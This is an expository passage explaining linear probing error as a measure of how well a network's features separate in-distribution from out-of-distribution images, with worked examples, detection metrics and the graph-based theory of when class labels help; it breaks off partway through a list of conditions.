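# Linear probing error as a measure of how well a representation separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution data

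## What does it mean for a representation to separate familiar from unfamiliar data?

Linear probing error measures how well a neural network's internal representation separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. To compute it, researchers pass both kinds of input through a trained network, record the numbers the network computes for each input, and train a simple linear classifier to tell the two kinds apart using only those numbers. The error is the share of inputs that the classifier mislabels. The measure is used in research on out-of-distribution detection, which aims to flag inputs unlike the model's training data so that a system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person.

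### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Many experiments train a network to sort small photographs into the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a standard collection with 50,000 training images. The classes include lions, tigers and leopards, but no house cats. New photographs of the 100 classes, from the same source as the training images, are in-distribution (ID) data. Data from any other distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD). A photograph of a house cat is OOD here because its class is missing from the training set. Any answer the network gives will be wrong, because "cat" is not among the 100 possible answers.

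Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noticed that the field had no formal definition of OOD data and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detectors. They call a distribution OOD if some region contains nearly all of its probability and almost none of the ID distribution's. Both distributions are over pairs of an input and its label, so a cat photograph is OOD relative to CIFAR-100 even if it closely resembles one of its leopards, because CIFAR-100 has no "cat" label. A detector receives only the image, which is why some OOD data is much harder to detect than the rest.

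Researchers call the hard cases near OOD and the easy ones far OOD. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, Zhang and colleagues treat CIFAR-10 images as near OOD. CIFAR-10 is a related dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles, including cats, which CIFAR-100 lacks. Their far OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. Whether an image is near or far depends on the training data. In *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Sun and Li (2024) describe a classifier trained on Ragdoll and Sphynx cats, for which a Scottish Fold is near OOD and a dog is far OOD. A dog is near OOD for the CIFAR-100 classifier because its classes include wolves and foxes.

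The labels "near" and "far" are less reliable on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues found that they could not clearly divide the OOD sets by the meanings of so many classes, so they grouped the sets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them. They classify OpenImage-O as far OOD, while *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) classifies it as near. A "near OOD" result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which images the experiment used.

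Unfamiliar data can show two kinds of shift. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a new class, such as a house cat. In covariate shift, the input looks different but its class stays the same, as with a blurred tiger. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, and images of house numbers differ from CIFAR-100 on both. *COOkeD* (2025) uses this distinction to define near OOD data as showing only semantic shift and far OOD data as showing covariate shift as well.

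*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) found no consensus in the literature on whether a detector should flag the blurred tiger. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as ID because "dog" is still the right answer. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, counts a dog as OOD if it looks very different from the dogs in the training set, for instance because its breed was missing. The experiments on linear probing error use OOD data with new classes, so OOD here implies a semantic shift, with or without a covariate shift.

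### Why a classifier can be confident about an unknown class

The CIFAR-100 classifier ends by computing 100 raw scores, called logits, which the softmax function converts into 100 probabilities that sum to one. There is no option for "none of these". The network was trained only to tell the 100 classes apart, so if a house cat has the traits that distinguish leopards from the other classes, the output can be "leopard" with high probability. The input doesn't even need to resemble the whole animal. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-versus-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. If the picture happens to contain a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it as one or the other.

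Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured the effect by training a network on CIFAR-100 and averaging the probability of its top class over several image sets. The average was 0.751 on CIFAR-100's own test images, 0.560 on CIFAR-10 and 0.570 on house numbers. Equal probability for each of the 100 classes would give 0.01. Confidence was lower on unfamiliar images, but it was higher on random noise (0.614) than on CIFAR-10's photographs of objects such as cats and trucks.

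They also proved a theorem about ReLU networks, whose units replace negative values with zero. If almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor, the network behaves as a single linear function beyond some point. The gaps between the logits then grow in proportion to the factor, and the probability of one class approaches 1. The theorem needs only a mild condition on the weights. It does not apply directly to real images, because pixel values have an upper limit, so the measured averages are better evidence for images.

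### Features, frozen networks and probes

A network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list at the layer just before the logits is usually called the features, or the representation. In the networks that Du and colleagues trained, it has 512 numbers, so each image corresponds to a point in a 512-dimensional space. Images can separate into classes late in a network, with the greatest changes in a few layers close to the output. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, followed ImageNet photographs through a very deep network, ResNet152, and found that animals separated from objects at layer 97 and that clusters for the final classes emerged around layer 140.

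The features can contain distinctions that the output lacks. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so a change in the features that keeps every sum the same does not affect the output. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a blind spot shared by all detectors that work from logits. With 512 features and 100 logits, there are at least 412 independent directions in which the features can change without changing the logits. Images of a house cat and a leopard could therefore have the same logits but different features.

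A linear probe can test whether a representation separates familiar from unfamiliar data. The probe is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and picks a class from the totals. With two classes, this amounts to drawing one flat boundary through feature space. While the probe trains, the experimenter freezes the network by holding all its weights fixed, so the probe cannot improve the representation it measures.

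Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the probe under that name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and compared it to a thermometer placed at many points in a network. They mention a forerunner from 2011, in which Montavon and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to a transformed version of each layer's features. Alain and Bengio wanted to explain why later layers are more useful for classification, even though a layer can never contain more information about the input than the layer before it. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same image file printed as a page of code. The code contains at least as much information, but nobody could quickly recognize the lion in it. Linear probes measure this usable kind of information. In ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, the error of probes that predicted the image's class fell from 99% at the raw pixels to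 31% after the last block of layers.

Training a linear probe is a convex problem, meaning it has no false optima where the training can get stuck, so two careful experimenters should measure nearly the same error. But a low error doesn't by itself prove that training the network produced the separation. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained network with random weights already reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

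Probing became a standard test through work on networks that learn without labels, which have no class outputs and therefore no accuracy to report. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) trained a network called SimCLR to match differently altered copies of the same photograph. They then froze it, trained a linear classifier on its features, and used the test accuracy as a proxy for the quality of the representation. The accuracy on ImageNet was 76.5%, equal to that of a ResNet-50 trained with labels from the start. Chen and colleagues already called this procedure widely used, and it is still routine, for instance in *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025). Researchers also probe language models. *LPASS* (2025) describes placing a probe after each layer to predict properties such as the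 number of lines in a piece of code.

The image probes described so far are class probes, which predict the ordinary ID classes. Alain and Bengio noted that a probe could use any other labels just as well. In 2024, Du and colleagues used linear probing with the labels "ID" and "OOD", which gives an ID-versus-OOD probe. On CIFAR-100, a class probe trains on the 100 class labels without any unfamiliar images, such as cats. An ID-versus-OOD probe can ignore the class labels, but it needs unfamiliar images labeled as OOD.

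A network can classify familiar data well and still fail to separate it from unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The network didn't need features that distinguish cats from dogs to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, and the features of the dogs largely overlapped with those of the cats. A detector based on distances in feature space did barely better than chance.

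### Measuring a detector: AUROC and FPR95

Suppose that a detector gives every image a score, with higher scores for images that seem less familiar, and that ten test images receive these:

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID images | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| Five OOD images | 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image. The images in the table form 25 pairs of one OOD image and one ID image. The OOD image scores higher in 23 of them. The two exceptions pair the ID image that scores 7 with the OOD images that score 5 and 6. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 92%. Random scoring would give 50% on average, and a perfect ranking would give 100%.

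FPR95 is the false positive rate at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images as familiar. Lower is better. With five ID images, the threshold must accept all five, so it accepts every score up to 7. It also accepts two of the five OOD images, so the FPR95 is 40%. If the one odd ID image had scored 4.5 instead of 7, the FPR95 would be zero.

A threshold between 4 and 5 would misclassify one image in ten. The three measures therefore give 92%, 40% and 10% for the same ten scores. Linear probing error is a measure of the third kind, the share of mistakes at the probe's best boundary.

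The definition of FPR95 also varies. Du and colleagues treat ID images as the positive class, as in the calculation above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, so their threshold flags 95% of the OOD images, and FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD. On the ten scores, this lowers FPR95 from 40% to 20%, while the AUROC stays at 92%.

For example, Hein and colleagues used the top-class probability of their CIFAR-100 classifier to detect CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC was about 72% and the FPR95 about 86%, so a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted most of the unfamiliar ones.

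### Scores that need no OOD examples

An engineer who deploys a classifier seldom knows what unfamiliar inputs it will receive, so most practical detectors use a post-hoc score, a number computed from an already trained model without any OOD examples. The engineer sets the threshold using only ID data, for example so that 95% of it passes. Some post-hoc scores use the logits, including maximum softmax probability (the top-class probability) and the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number. Others use the features.

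The k-nearest-neighbour score belongs to the feature-based group. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, compute it as follows. They take the features of every training image, rescale each list of features to length one, and store the results. A test image gets the same treatment. They then sort the stored points by their distance from the test point $z^*$, and the score is the distance to the $k$-th closest one:

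$$r_k(z^*) = \lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

A large value means the test image lies where training images are sparse in feature space. Using the $k$-th neighbour instead of the nearest prevents a single stray training image from making an unfamiliar input look familiar. Sun and colleagues chose $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, and $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. Some later work, such as *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), uses cosine distance, which ranks rescaled features in the same order.

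The nearest-neighbour method makes no assumption about the shape of the classes in feature space. An older method, the Mahalanobis distance, models each class as a Gaussian distribution and measures how far a test point lies from the nearest class centre. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, Sun and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 29% for nearest neighbours and 38% for Mahalanobis on the same network.

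Both methods assume that unfamiliar images lie far from familiar ones in feature space, but Li and colleagues object that they often do not. Only a few directions in that space distinguish a given kind of OOD data from the ID data, and without OOD examples there is no reliable way to tell which. Suppose that house cats differ from leopards in one direction out of 512. An ID-versus-OOD probe, trained on labelled examples of both, can put nearly all its weight on that direction. The nearest-neighbour distance also includes the other 511, where ordinary variation among the images can hide the difference.

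Li and colleagues compared the two situations on twelve models, with ImageNet as ID data and a difficult set of new classes as OOD data. A linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD data, which they call the Oracle, consistently had a higher AUROC than the best of six post-hoc scores. A detector can therefore miss a cat for two reasons. The cat's features may coincide with a leopard's, in which case no detector that uses those features can catch it. Or the features may differ, but in a direction that a detector cannot identify without OOD examples.

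## How is linear probing error defined and computed?

### The best flat boundary

Suppose an experimenter has the features of $N$ ID images and $M$ OOD images from a frozen network, with $k$ numbers for each image. An ID-versus-OOD probe turns these into two weighted sums, a score for "ID" and a score for "OOD", and the higher score decides its answer. Du and colleagues define linear probing error as the lowest error rate that any choice of weights can achieve:

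$$R(Z)=\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N+M}\sum_{z\in Z}\mathbb{1}\left[\,y(z)\neq g_\theta(z)\,\right]$$

Here $Z$ is the pooled set of $N+M$ feature vectors, and $\theta$ holds the probe's weights, $k$ for each of its two scores. For a feature vector $z$, $y(z)$ is the true label and $g_\theta(z)$ is the predicted label. Each term in the sum is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Because the error is the minimum over $\theta$, it is a property of the features and not of any particular probe.

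Apart from ties, the error cannot exceed 50%, because exchanging the probe's two sets of weights reverses every answer. A probe that is wrong for 70% of the images would then be wrong for only 30%.

Du and colleagues adapted the formula from *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021), which defined "linear probe error" as the error of the best linear classifier on a representation. In that paper, the classifier predicts ordinary classes such as dog and cat. It labels many altered copies of a photograph, such as blurred or cropped ones, and outputs the most common label. Du and colleagues replaced the classes with "ID" and "OOD" and dropped the vote over altered copies.

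### The missing intercept

Most linear classifiers add a constant, called an intercept, to the score for every input. The published definition of linear probing error has no intercept, and omitting it can change the result completely.

If a network's only feature equals 1 for every ID image and 3 for every OOD image, a threshold at 2 separates the two groups perfectly. But a linear probe without an intercept scores each label by multiplying the feature by that label's weight, so whenever the feature is positive, the probe picks the label with the larger weight. It therefore gives every image the same label, and its error is 50% when there are equal numbers of ID and OOD images.

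With more features, the boundary without an intercept is a flat surface through the origin, so it never separates a feature vector from a longer one pointing in the same direction. If OOD images differ from ID images mainly in the length of their feature vectors, the definition gives a high error even though a threshold on length would separate them.

Appending a constant feature, equal to 1 for every image, fixes this, because the feature's weights act as an intercept. This may make little difference in a representation with hundreds of features, because some weighted sum of the existing features may already be almost constant. Standard software includes an intercept in a linear layer unless the user turns it off, so an experiment may use one even if its formula does not include one. The remaining examples in this section assume an intercept.

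### From the definition to an experiment

The experiment has six steps, shown here with the settings that Du and colleagues used:

1. Train a network on the ID data and freeze it. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, for 200 epochs (passes through the data).
2. Run ID and OOD images through the network and store the 512 features of each.
3. Label each stored vector "ID" or "OOD".
4. Split the vectors into a training part and a test part. When the test used the same kind of OOD data as the training, they trained on 75% of the OOD images and tested on the rest.
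5. Fit the linear classifier to the training part. They used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch, for 50 epochs with 512 images per batch.
6. Count the mistakes on the test part.

The formula omits the split in step 4 and uses the same images to find the best weights and to count mistakes. An experimenter holds out a test part because a probe with many weights can fit chance patterns in its training images, so its error on those images would be too low. The held-out error estimates how often the probe would misclassify new images from the same two sources.

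Step 2 requires a choice of layer. During training, the networks had an extra part, called a projection, on top of the usual features. Du and colleagues took the features before the projection when CIFAR-10 was the ID data, and those from the projection layer when CIFAR-100 was the ID data. A difference between their results on the two datasets could therefore be partly due to the different layers used.

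### Why the probe trains on a smooth loss

Gradient descent improves a classifier through small changes to its weights. The share of mistakes gives almost no guidance about which changes to make, because it changes only when the boundary crosses an image. Finding the weights with the fewest mistakes by other means is computationally hard in general. Experimenters therefore minimize a smooth substitute and then count the mistakes. Common substitutes are cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the right label, and squared error.

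The substitute can lead to a different boundary. Suppose that two ID images have a single feature equal to 0 and 1, and that three OOD images have it equal to 2, 3 and 20. Any threshold between 1 and 2 makes no mistakes. A least-squares fit puts the threshold at about 2.23, which mislabels the OOD image at 2 and gives an error of 20%. Squared error penalizes scores that are too high as well as too low, and a steeper line would give the image at 20 a score far above its target. Cross-entropy doesn't penalize a score for being right by a wide margin, so a probe trained on it for long enough would place the threshold near 1.5 and make no mistakes.

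The distinction between mistakes and loss also matters for reading published numbers. Du and colleagues list an "LP error" for each experiment, and for one probe, trained on a broad collection of random images and tested on textures, the average over three runs is 1.05. A share of mistakes cannot exceed 1, and their appendix calls the measure the "linear probing loss", so the column probably contains the average value of a smooth loss. The numbers can still show which of two representations did better, but the value of 0.27 they report for CIFAR-10 images as near OOD data does not mean that the probe mislabelled 27% of the images.

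### A bound from least squares

Squared error is useful for theory because a formula gives its exact minimum. Du and colleagues use that minimum as an upper bound on linear probing error. They take the argument from *When and How Does Known Class Help Discover Unknown Ones?* (2023), which applied it to a probe that sorts unlabelled images into new classes.

The target scores for an image are 1 for its true label and 0 for the other label. Let the probe's actual scores be $a$ for the true label and $b$ for the other. If the probe gets the image wrong, then $b\geq a$, and the squared error on that image satisfies

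$$(1-a)^2+b^2\ \geq\ \tfrac12\,(1-a+b)^2\ \geq\ \tfrac12 .$$

The first step holds because $u^2+v^2$ is never less than half of $(u+v)^2$. The second holds because $b-a$ is at least zero. Every mistake therefore adds at least one half to the total squared error, so the number of mistakes is at most twice that total. Dividing by the number of images and choosing the best weights gives

$$R(Z)\ \leq\ \frac{2}{N+M}\,\min_\theta\lVert Y-Z\theta\rVert_F^2\ =\ \frac{2}{N+M}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left((I-ZZ^\dagger)\,YY^\top\right).$$

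In this formula, each row of $Z$ holds the features of one image, $Y$ holds the target scores in the same order, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries. The best weights are $Z^\dagger Y$, where $Z^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $Z$. $ZZ^\dagger Y$ is the closest that weighted sums of the features can come to the target scores. The trace measures the part of the target scores that the features cannot reproduce linearly.

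*When and How Does Known Class Help Discover Unknown Ones?* illustrates the leftover with a toy example of four objects: a red cube, a red sphere, a blue cube and a blue sphere. The probe must separate red from blue. If the features encode color, weighted sums can reproduce the labels exactly, so the leftover and the error are both zero. If the features are instead a constant and a number that encodes shape, the two cubes have identical features, as do the two spheres, so the best scores are one half for every label of every object. The total squared error is then 2, and the bound is $\tfrac{2}{4}\times 2=1$, or 100%, while the true linear probing error is 50%.

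A low bound therefore guarantees a low error, but the bound can be high even when a perfect boundary exists. For the five images with features 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20, the bound is about 71%, while the lowest possible error is zero. Du and colleagues write that the bound behaves similarly to the error, but their proof establishes only the inequality. Their theorem about class labels compares bounds, so it does not directly compare errors.

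### Two Gaussian clouds

The bound and the usual detection measures are easiest to compare when the feature distributions are known. Suppose ID and OOD images are equally common, and each image has a single feature. This feature follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 in both groups, but its mean is $d$ standard deviations higher for OOD images.

The best threshold is halfway between the means, $d/2$ from each. An ID image falls above it with probability $\Phi(-d/2)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $x$. An OOD image falls below it with the same probability, so the linear probing error is $\Phi(-d/2)$.

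AUROC depends on the difference between the features of a random OOD image and a random ID image. That difference is itself Gaussian, with mean $d$ and variance 2, so it is positive with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, which is the AUROC. The least-squares bound works out to $4/(4+d^2)$. With very large samples, the measures come to:

| $d$ | Linear probing error | AUROC | FPR95 | Least-squares bound |
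|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 76.0% | 74.0% | 80% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 92.1% | 36.1% | 50% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 98.3% | 8.8% | 31% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 99.8% | 0.9% | 20% |

In this example, when AUROC is 92%, the probe misclassifies about one image in six. As the ID and OOD data separate, FPR95 goes from above the probe's error to below it, because the FPR95 threshold stays fixed near the edge of the ID data while the probe's threshold moves with the OOD data. The bound also falls, but much more slowly than the error.

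The same results hold for many features if both clouds have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary together. The distance then becomes

$$d=\sqrt{(\mu_{\text{OOD}}-\mu_{\text{ID}})^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mu_{\text{OOD}}-\mu_{\text{ID}})}\,,$$

where $\mu_{\text{ID}}$ and $\mu_{\text{OOD}}$ are the two means. Dividing by the covariance makes a shift count for more in directions where images ordinarily vary little. In this setting no curved boundary can do better than the best flat one.

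### Unequal numbers of ID and OOD images

Linear probing error is an average over the pooled ID and OOD images, so it depends on the proportion of each. With 10,000 ID images and 500 OOD images, a probe that labels every image "ID" has an error of only 4.8% (500/10,500), even though it does not separate the two at all.

Even a probe that has learned something can score little better than always answering "ID". Suppose the two Gaussian clouds with $d=2$ are sampled at a ratio of 20 ID images to 1 OOD image. Because ID images are so common, the threshold with the fewest mistakes moves up to about 2.5 standard deviations above the ID mean, beyond even the OOD mean. The error is 3.9%, less than one percentage point better than always answering "ID", and the probe misses 69% of the OOD images. The error on the same features was 15.9% with equal numbers, so the decrease comes entirely from the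 change in the mixture.

One solution is to report the balanced error, the average of the error rates on ID and OOD images. A probe that labels every image ID then has a balanced error of 50%. The two groups also need equal weight during training, since otherwise the probe will still favor the larger one. Another solution is to report AUROC, which compares one OOD image with one ID image at a time and so does not depend on the ratio in the test set. The AUROC is 92.1% for the Gaussian clouds at either ratio, and 50% for a probe that gives every image the same score. Some authors report the AUROC of the probe, or OOD separability, instead of its error.

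A linear probing error is hard to interpret unless you know how many ID and OOD images are in the test set. A classifier that always predicts the larger group has an error equal to the smaller group's share of the test set, so readers should at least compare the probing error with that share.

### Total variation and the proxy A-distance

Balanced linear probing error is closely related to older ways of measuring the distance between two distributions. Let $P$ be the distribution of ID features and $Q$ that of OOD features. Any classifier that separates the two amounts to a region $A$ of feature space in which it answers "ID". It is wrong about ID features outside the region and OOD features inside it, so its balanced error is

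$$\tfrac12\left[\,1-P(A)+Q(A)\,\right]=\tfrac12\left[\,1-\bigl(P(A)-Q(A)\bigr)\right].$$

The best classifier uses the region whose probability differs most between $P$ and $Q$. That difference is the total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The lowest balanced error any classifier can reach is therefore $(1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q))/2$.

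A linear probe separates ID from OOD features with a single flat boundary, so its balanced error is at least as high as that of the best possible classifier, and often higher. Suppose a single feature has the same mean on ID and OOD data, but three times the standard deviation on OOD data. The best classifier uses two thresholds, labeling values within about 1.57 ID standard deviations of the mean as ID, and its balanced error is 25.8%. A linear probe has only one threshold, and its lowest possible balanced error is 37.9%.

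Researchers in domain adaptation use the same quantity on another scale. They study how well a model trained on data from one source will work on data from a different source. In a theory published in 2010, Ben-David and colleagues measured the distance between two sources using only the regions that a chosen family of classifiers can produce. To estimate such a distance, researchers train a classifier to tell the sources apart and convert its error $\varepsilon$ into the proxy A-distance:

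$$\hat d_A = 2\,(1-2\varepsilon).$$

The proxy A-distance is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no mistakes. If the classifier is linear and works on frozen features, with equal numbers of examples from both sources, $\varepsilon$ is a linear probing error. The Gaussian clouds at $d=2$, with an error of 15.9%, have a proxy A-distance of 1.37.

Researchers in domain adaptation and OOD detection usually want opposite results. Ben-David and colleagues' theory bounds a model's error on the new source by its error on the old source plus other terms, one of which grows with the distance. A small distance therefore helps when both sources have the same classes. In OOD detection, the unfamiliar images belong to new classes, so a large distance is desirable.

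### Classifier two-sample tests

Statisticians train the same kind of classifier to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. The review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) credits the idea to Friedman (2004). Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a procedure much like the one for linear probing error. They label the two samples 0 and 1, shuffle them, split them into training and test sets, train a classifier, and measure its accuracy on the test set. They assume samples of equal size, which avoids class imbalance.

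If the two distributions are identical, the classifier has a 1/2 chance of labeling each test point correctly. Its accuracy on $n$ test points then has mean 1/2 and variance of about $1/(4n)$. With 1,000 test points, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 52.6% would be significant at the conventional 5% level. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also value accuracy for its interpretable units, since it is related to the share of examples that a classifier can tell apart.

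In *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, Ramdas and Wasserman (2016) examined how efficiently a classifier's accuracy can be used to test whether two distributions differ. They considered two Gaussian distributions with the same known covariance and used the linear classifier that Fisher devised for this case. They found that, with large samples, the test's ability to detect a difference in means improves at the best possible rate as the problem gets easier.

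For their two-sample tests, Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained neural networks that learn their own features from the two samples, whereas an ID-versus-OOD linear probe has to use the frozen network's features. A failure to separate the samples therefore has a different meaning for the probe. If its error is near 50%, the images may still be easy to distinguish by other features or with a curved boundary.

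In OOD detection, it is usually obvious that the two datasets come from different distributions, as with photographs of house cats and CIFAR-100. We need to know how much their features differ. Suppose a probe has an error of 47% on 5,000 ID and 5,000 OOD test images. That is six standard deviations better than chance, so the difference is certainly real, but a detector that is wrong nearly half the time has no practical use.

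### Other meanings of the name

The term "linear probing error" does not always refer to telling ID from OOD data, even in papers about OOD detection. Wang and Li (2024), in *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization*, use it for mistakes about ordinary classes. In their example, the ID data consists of sketches of angels and tigers. Paintings of angels and tigers show a covariate shift, and pandas are a new class. Their linear probing error is the share of paintings for which a class probe, trained on ID data, gives the wrong class. It does not involve the pandas at all. The table compares the definitions:

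| Source | What the probe predicts | Where its mistakes count |
|---|---|---|
| HaoChen and colleagues | Ordinary classes | Images of those classes |
| *When and How Does Known Class Help Discover Unknown Ones?* | New classes | Unlabelled images of the new classes |
| Du and colleagues | ID or OOD | ID and OOD images together |
| Wang and Li | ID classes | Images with a covariate shift |

The second definition in the table also gives a count of mistakes instead of a share.

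Wang and Li measure the separation between ID images and new classes in another way. They take the average squared distance between the features of a random ID image and those of a random image from a new class:

$$S(f)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x_{\text{ID}})-f(x_{\text{OOD}})\rVert_2^2 .$$

This number differs from a probe's error because it includes the ordinary variation within each group as well as the gap between them. Suppose that 512 independent features all have variance 1 and that ID and OOD images have the same distribution. The average squared distance is then 1,024. If the OOD mean moves by two standard deviations along one feature, the squared distance rises by 0.4%, to 1,028, while the linear probing error falls from 50% to 15.9%. Multiplying every feature by 10 makes the squared distance 100 times as large but leaves the best probe's error unchanged.

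The similar phrase "OOD error" usually does not refer to detection. Xie and colleagues (2023) use it for an ordinary classifier's error on shifted images of the classes it was trained on. They try to predict that error from how well the features separate those classes from one another, not how well they separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution data.

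## Can theory predict when class labels will lower the error?

Du and colleagues tried to prove when training a network with class labels for the ID images lowers the linear probing error of its features. They expected labels to help most with near OOD data. In their example, the ID classes are Ragdoll and Sphynx cats. A network trained without labels may group all cats together, including a Scottish Fold. Training with labels separates the Ragdolls and Sphynxes into two tighter groups, and the Scottish Fold may then fall outside both. A dog is already far from the cats without labels, so adding them can improve its separation only slightly.

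The argument represents the images as a graph, which makes this intuition precise enough to calculate with. But several of its steps fail or need very strong assumptions, so its conclusion is only a hypothesis to test.

### Images as a graph

Training begins by making altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping, blurring or changing the colors. These copies are called views, and every possible view of an ID photograph is a vertex of the graph. The weight of the edge between two views $x$ and $x'$ is the probability that both come from the same photograph:

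$$w_{xx'}=\mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\left[\,T(x\mid\bar x)\,T(x'\mid\bar x)\,\right]$$

Here $T(x\mid\bar x)$ is the probability that photograph $\bar x$ produces view $x$, and the average runs over all ID photographs.

Suppose there are only two photographs, both of Ragdolls. Each produces a view of its whole cat with probability 0.8 and the same close-up of white fur with probability 0.2. The edge between either whole-cat view and the fur view has weight $\tfrac12\times0.8\times0.2=0.08$. The two whole-cat views have no edge between them, because no single photograph produces both, but they are connected indirectly through the fur view.

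Labels add direct edges between views of the same class. If $q_i(x)$ is the probability that a random photograph of class $i$ produces view $x$, the new weight is

$$w^{(l)}_{xx'}=\phi_u\,w_{xx'}+\phi_l\sum_i q_i(x)\,q_i(x'),$$

where $\phi_u$ and $\phi_l$ set the relative importance of the two kinds of edge. HaoChen and colleagues introduced the graph without labels and called it the augmentation graph. *When and How Does Known Class Help Discover Unknown Ones?* added the label edges.

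### Features from eigenvectors

Let $A$ be the matrix of edge weights. Dividing each entry by the square root of the product of the two views' total edge weights gives the normalized matrix $\tilde A$, in which heavily connected views no longer dominate. An eigenvector of $\tilde A$ assigns one number to each view. If its eigenvalue is large, strongly connected views mostly have similar numbers. For instance, when Ragdolls and Sphynxes form two groups that are weakly connected to each other, one of the leading eigenvectors is positive on one group and negative on the other.

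The features are the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. With the eigenvectors as the columns of $V_k$ and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of $\Sigma_k$, this is

$$F=V_k\,\Sigma_k^{1/2}.$$

No other choice of $k$ numbers per view makes $FF^\top$ a closer approximation to $\tilde A$ in squared error.

Real photographs have far too many possible views for anyone to write the matrix down. HaoChen and colleagues solved this with the spectral contrastive loss, which a network can minimize on small batches of images. Without labels and with $\phi_u=1$, it is

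$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[h(x)^\top h(x^+)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(h(x)^\top h(x^-)\bigr)^2\right].$$

Here $h(x)$ is the network's output for view $x$, $x^+$ is another view of the same photograph, and $x^-$ is a view of an independently chosen photograph. The first term makes the features of matching views similar, and the second makes the features of unrelated views close to perpendicular. With each view's features rescaled by the square root of its total edge weight, the squared error between $\tilde A$ and $FF^\top$ expands to this loss plus a constant. The version with labels also treats views of two photographs from the same class as matching.

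Training on the loss gives the same features as the eigenvectors only if the network reaches the minimum and is flexible enough to assign any features to any view. Real networks meet these conditions only approximately.

### Features for OOD images

The network trains on ID images alone, so OOD images are not in the graph. Du and colleagues describe each OOD image by its similarities to all the ID views, which form one row of a matrix $\tilde A_{\text{OI}}$. They then choose OOD features whose products with the ID features match these similarities as closely as possible in squared error. The solution is

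$$F_{\text{OOD}}=\tilde A_{\text{OI}}\,V_k\,\Sigma_k^{-1/2}.$$

The ID features stay fixed, so the network needs no retraining. Statisticians call this approach out-of-sample extension.

The same formula applies to ID views. Because $\tilde A V_k=V_k\Sigma_k$, replacing $\tilde A_{\text{OI}}$ with $\tilde A$ gives back $V_k\Sigma_k^{1/2}$. So, apart from a final rescaling, an OOD image gets the features that an ID view with the same similarities would have. A probe can separate OOD images from ID views only if their similarities follow different patterns and the top $k$ eigenvectors capture the difference.

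The formula is an assumption about how networks generalize. A real network computes the features of a Scottish Fold with its trained layers, and those features may not match the formula.

### The two theorems

Let $\bar R$ be the least-squares upper bound on linear probing error. The theorems concern the amount by which labels lower this bound:

$$\mathcal G=\bar R_{\text{without labels}}-\bar R_{\text{with labels}}$$

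Theorem 1 states that $\mathcal G$ is at least $\phi_l$ times a positive factor times an expression $\epsilon$. That expression depends mainly on how strongly the ID views are connected without labels, how similar the OOD images are to them, and how often photographs of each class produce each view. Theorem 2 adds conditions and replaces $\epsilon$ with a simpler lower bound:

$$\epsilon\ \geq\ \left[\,1+\lVert\tilde A_{\text{OI}}\rVert_F^2\left(2N^2-\lVert\tilde A\rVert_F^2\right)\right]\sum_i\lVert q_i\rVert^2$$

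$N$ is the number of ID views, and both matrices are the versions without labels. Du and colleagues conclude that labels help most under three conditions:

- The OOD images are very similar to the ID images, which makes $\lVert\tilde A_{\text{OI}}\rVert_F$ large. This is the near OOD case.
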